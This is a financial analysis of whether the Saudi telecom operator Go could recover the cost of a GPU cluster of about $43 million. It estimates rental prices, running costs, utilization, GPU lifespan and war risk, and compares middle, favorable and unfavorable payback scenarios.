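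State-backed credit is another possibility. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). MCIT offers AI data center investors help with capital spending and promises to decide within four months of receiving a complete application. It is unconfirmed whether a project as small as Go's would qualify.

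Go has other uses for its cash. At the end of 2025 it had promised SAR 58 million to contractors and equipment suppliers, and SAR 40 million of its cash was restricted. It may owe up to SAR 46.7 million more for its purchase of Ejad Tech, depending on that company's results. Its radio license requires it to extend its 5G network by the end of 2027.

Slow-paying customers are a bigger concern. Go's profit rose last year, but the cash from its operations fell from SAR 216 million to SAR 116 million. Government bodies owed it SAR 231 million at the end of December, 59% more than nine months earlier. Go had set aside SAR 125 million for bills it may never collect, equal to 22% of everything customers owed. Government bodies are also the most likely customers for its GPUs, so Go could rent out the whole cluster and still wait months for the money.

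### Calculating the payback period

The payback period is the time until income, less running costs, equals the sum invested:

Payback in years = C / (N × 8,760 × u × r − O)

C is the sum invested, N the number of GPUs, u utilization, r the price per GPU-hour and O the yearly running costs. There are 8,760 hours in a year.

For example, 700 GPUs rented out 60% of the time at $2.50 an hour each would earn about $9.2 million a year. Recovering a $49.6 million investment would then take about 5.4 years, not counting running costs. But $2.50 is close to the hourly rental price of an H100, a GPU from 2022. If Go buys newer GPUs, it will probably get fewer of them and charge more for each.

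### GPU rental prices in late 2026

Advertised prices can be a poor guide to what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. An index of actual transactions was $2.74, 22% less, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Part of the gap may be because the two measures cover different providers.

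Newer GPUs cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in the week to November 28. "Implied" usually means calculated from other market data, so signed contracts may be cheaper.

The H100 price provides a rough check. A B300 has about 3.4 times the computing power of an H100 by the measure used in US export rules, so it would rent for about $9.40 at the same price per unit of computing. But that measure counts very low-precision arithmetic, which doesn't suit every job. For 16-bit work, which is common in training, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast, which implies a price of $6.30.

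The middle case therefore starts from $8.42, which is the B300 figure less the 22% gap seen for the H100. Assuming the price then falls by 15% a year, it would average about $6.25 over five years. Rounding down to $6 allows for small discounts to customers who reserve GPUs for long periods.

### Running costs and the middle case

No source gives Go's running costs, so the figures below are estimates for 464 B300 GPUs. They assume a contract value of $43.1 million before VAT.

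| Yearly cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.5 kW per GPU at SAR 0.30 ($0.08) per kilowatt-hour | $0.8 million |
| Staff | 12 people at $100,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Software, support and spare parts | 4% of the contract value | $1.7 million |
| Space, insurance and network | Use of Go's own hall | $0.5 million |
| Financing | 4.5% of the contract value, about what Go's deposits earn | $1.9 million |
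| Total | | $6.2 million |

The electricity price is an assumption too. MCIT promises investors competitive rates fixed for 15 years but doesn't publish them. Even at twice the assumed price, payback would take only about six months longer.

At 60% utilization, also an assumption, the cluster would earn $14.6 million a year. That leaves $8.5 million after running costs, so Go would recover its $43.1 million in 5.1 years. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

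| Input | Worse value | Payback | Better value | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.00 | 38 years | $8.42 | 3.0 years |
| Utilization | 40% | 12 years | 80% | 3.2 years |
| Number of GPUs | 269 | 16 years | 794 (for $49.6 million) | 2.8 years |
| Running costs | 30% higher | 6.5 years | 30% lower | 4.2 years |

Price matters most because its plausible range is wide. A 10% drop in price would add about a year to the payback period, and so would a 10% drop in utilization, since the formula multiplies the two. A 10% rise in running costs would add only about five months. The number of GPUs could matter almost as much as price, but Go presumably knows it already.

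A project can pay back its cost and still be a poor investment. MCIT cites expected returns of 16% to 20% a year for AI data centers, in a catalogue meant to attract investors. To earn 16% a year over five years at 60% utilization, Go would have to average about $7.13 per GPU-hour.

Recovering the investment depends on customers renting the GPUs, prices holding up, the GPUs staying useful long enough, and the facility opening on time and continuing to run. A serious failure in any one of these could prevent Go from recovering its money.

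### Will customers rent the GPUs?

Demand for AI is growing fast. Customers paid for 79% more tokens in November 2026 than in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). A telecom operator can win some of this business. Ooredoo's Indonesian affiliate earned more from its GPU cloud in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

But worldwide demand won't necessarily fill a small cluster in Saudi Arabia. In the middle case, Go would need about SAR 55 million a year in GPU rent. Its "enterprise solutions" line, a rough guide to its experience selling IT services, brought in only SAR 13 million in the nine months to December 2025. Most of Go's recent growth came from fees for connecting other operators' calls, which has little to do with AI.

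High demand doesn't guarantee a profit either. CoreWeave, a large American GPU cloud company, had revenue of $1.36 billion in the third quarter of 2025 but lost $110 million, after paying $311 million in interest. Go faces less of this risk because it can pay for its GPUs without borrowing.

Go also needs relatively little business. At 60% utilization, customers would together rent an average of 278 GPUs. Go's revenue from companies and government bodies grew by SAR 80 million last year, so adding SAR 55 million in GPU rent would be a large increase but not implausible. The first premise is reasonable, though one signed contract for a few dozen GPUs would be better evidence than any market forecast.

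### Will prices hold?

GPU rental prices were mostly rising in late 2026. The H100, H200 and B200 all became more expensive in the last week of November. The B300's price fell by 5.7% but was still about 14% higher than the B200's.

However, the average price of using an AI model fell by 39% between October and November, so total spending grew by only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. Companies that rent GPUs will look for cheaper ones if they earn less per token. Humain could also undercut Go, and Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs will make the B300 less attractive.

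The price per token can fall without lowering the price per GPU-hour. If better software lets a GPU produce twice as many tokens, its owner can charge the same rent while the price of each token halves. EconoTimes also reports that GPU rental prices rose in November while model prices fell. But this covers only one month, and a few very cheap models could have pulled down the average model price.

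The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The fall in shares could hurt Go indirectly if AI companies ran short of money and gave up GPUs they had reserved, because their providers would have to find new customers and would probably cut prices. It doesn't directly reduce what a Riyadh hospital will pay for GPUs.

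Go depends less on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Its shares traded at about 11 times yearly earnings in August, and it doesn't need to sell new shares to pay 3T. A slump might even help Go if it made GPU servers cheaper before the contract was signed.

Long contracts are the best protection against falling prices. If a ministry reserved 256 GPUs for three years at $7 per GPU-hour, it would pay $15.7 million a year, more than the whole cluster earns in the middle case. Without such contracts, this is the weakest of the four premises, because Go can't control what other providers charge for GPUs, though it can influence how many customers it finds.

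### How long will the GPUs stay useful?

Companies disagree about how fast GPUs lose value. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI hardware over too many years. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, and Burry thought two to three years was a more realistic life. CoreWeave spreads the cost over six years. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

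The H100 came out in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for it in October 2026, which is good evidence that a GPU's useful life is longer than two or three years. But that price is about a quarter of the implied B300 price, so an older GPU can remain useful while earning much less than a new one.

An owner also has good reason to keep an old GPU running, because electricity for a B300 costs only about $0.20 an hour under the assumptions above. Once Go has paid for the hardware, it is better off renting out a GPU for $2 an hour than switching it off, even though that rate would not have justified buying it. Go could move older GPUs from training to running smaller models, where customers care less about having the newest chip.

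The useful life has a large effect on the break-even price, which is the average price per GPU-hour at which Go just recovers its investment:

Break-even price = (C / L + O) / (N × 8,760 × u)

L is the number of years the GPUs earn rent. With the other inputs from the middle case, Go would need $8.42 if they lasted three years, $6.95 for four, $6.06 for five and $5.48 for six. If Burry's estimate were right, Go would have to keep charging the middle case's starting price as the GPUs aged.

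Five years is a reasonable planning assumption for the GPUs' useful life. Go would then record a depreciation charge of about SAR 32 million a year, equal to 12% of last year's profit. Assuming six years would raise Go's reported profit at first, but it would not increase the rent the GPUs earn.

### Will the facility open on time and keep running?

Go's existing hall should save time, but upgrading its power and cooling or waiting for a US export license could still delay the opening.

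Even an experienced company like CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast after a developer was late with a data center. If Go's GPUs sat unused for six months of a five-year life after arriving, the break-even price would rise from $6.06 to $6.46. A delay before delivery would hurt less if Go hadn't paid much in advance. Go can reduce this risk by preparing the hall before the GPUs arrive and tying payments to working equipment.

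War is harder to plan for. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Amazon Web Services reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. No damage to a Saudi data center has been confirmed. Humain says it is on schedule, but this is weak evidence because the company has a commercial interest in reassuring investors.

The war seems to have had a modest effect on telecom operators' income. The Emirati operator du (2026) reported that regional events had weakened its business in March, but its profit for the quarter still grew by 15.5%. Go's revenue rose to about SAR 523 million in January through March, from SAR 489 million in the previous quarter. These results include only the first month of the war, and they are weak evidence about the danger to a building.

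A direct hit on any one site is unlikely but would be very costly, because Go's cluster would probably be in one place and ordinary property insurance often excludes acts of war. Customers could back up their data at a second Saudi site, but Go would have no spare GPUs there unless it bought more. Renewed fighting could also delay replacement parts and make foreign engineers unwilling to travel.

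Damage to undersea cables is a smaller problem for Go. A Riyadh bank connected to a Riyadh data center by a dedicated circuit doesn't need the cables to reach the GPUs it rents. Cable cuts in the Red Sea near Jeddah slowed internet traffic between Asia, the Middle East and Europe in September 2025, but MCIT counts more than 15 undersea cables landing in Saudi Arabia, on three international routes, and expects seven routes by 2030.

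Go's service could still depend on foreign connections, because customers might download models from abroad and its cloud software might have to contact a foreign server to check a license or a user's identity. A slow download would only be inconvenient, but a failed login could stop work. Go should test whether the service keeps working with its international connection switched off. If it does, local service during a cable failure would be an advantage over a cloud in Europe.

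### A favorable and an unfavorable case

Both cases below assume 464 GPUs and $43.1 million, so the differences come from the business rather than the hardware.

In the favorable case, Go signs several long contracts and reaches 80% utilization. Prices start at $8.42 and fall by 5% a year, and the GPUs earn rent for six years. Financing costs 3.3%, the lowest return on Go's deposits.

In the unfavorable case, Go finds few steady customers and utilization is 40%. It has to charge $6.30 at first to compete, prices fall by 30% a year, and the GPUs earn useful rent for only four years. Go also pays an extra $0.5 million a year for space, and financing costs 5.7%.

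| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Average price per GPU-hour | $7.40 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Useful life | 6 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Yearly rent | $24.1 million | $14.6 million | $6.5 million |
| Yearly running costs | $5.7 million | $6.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Payback period | 2.3 years | 5.1 years | Never |
| Break-even price | $3.95 | $6.06 | $11.05 |

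In the favorable case, Go could charge little more than half the expected price and still recover its investment. The cluster would bring in about SAR 74 million a year before financing costs, or 22% of the SAR 342 million Go earned last year before interest, tax, depreciation and similar charges.

In the unfavorable case, even the $10.85 implied price from late November would be too low to repay the investment. Go would probably keep the cluster running, because the rent would exceed all costs except financing by about $1.8 million a year. After four years, it would have recovered only about $7 million of its $43.1 million investment, ignoring any resale value. The remaining $36 million, or SAR 135 million, is about half of last year's profit. Go could survive that loss but would have less money for its 5G network and for replacing the GPUs.
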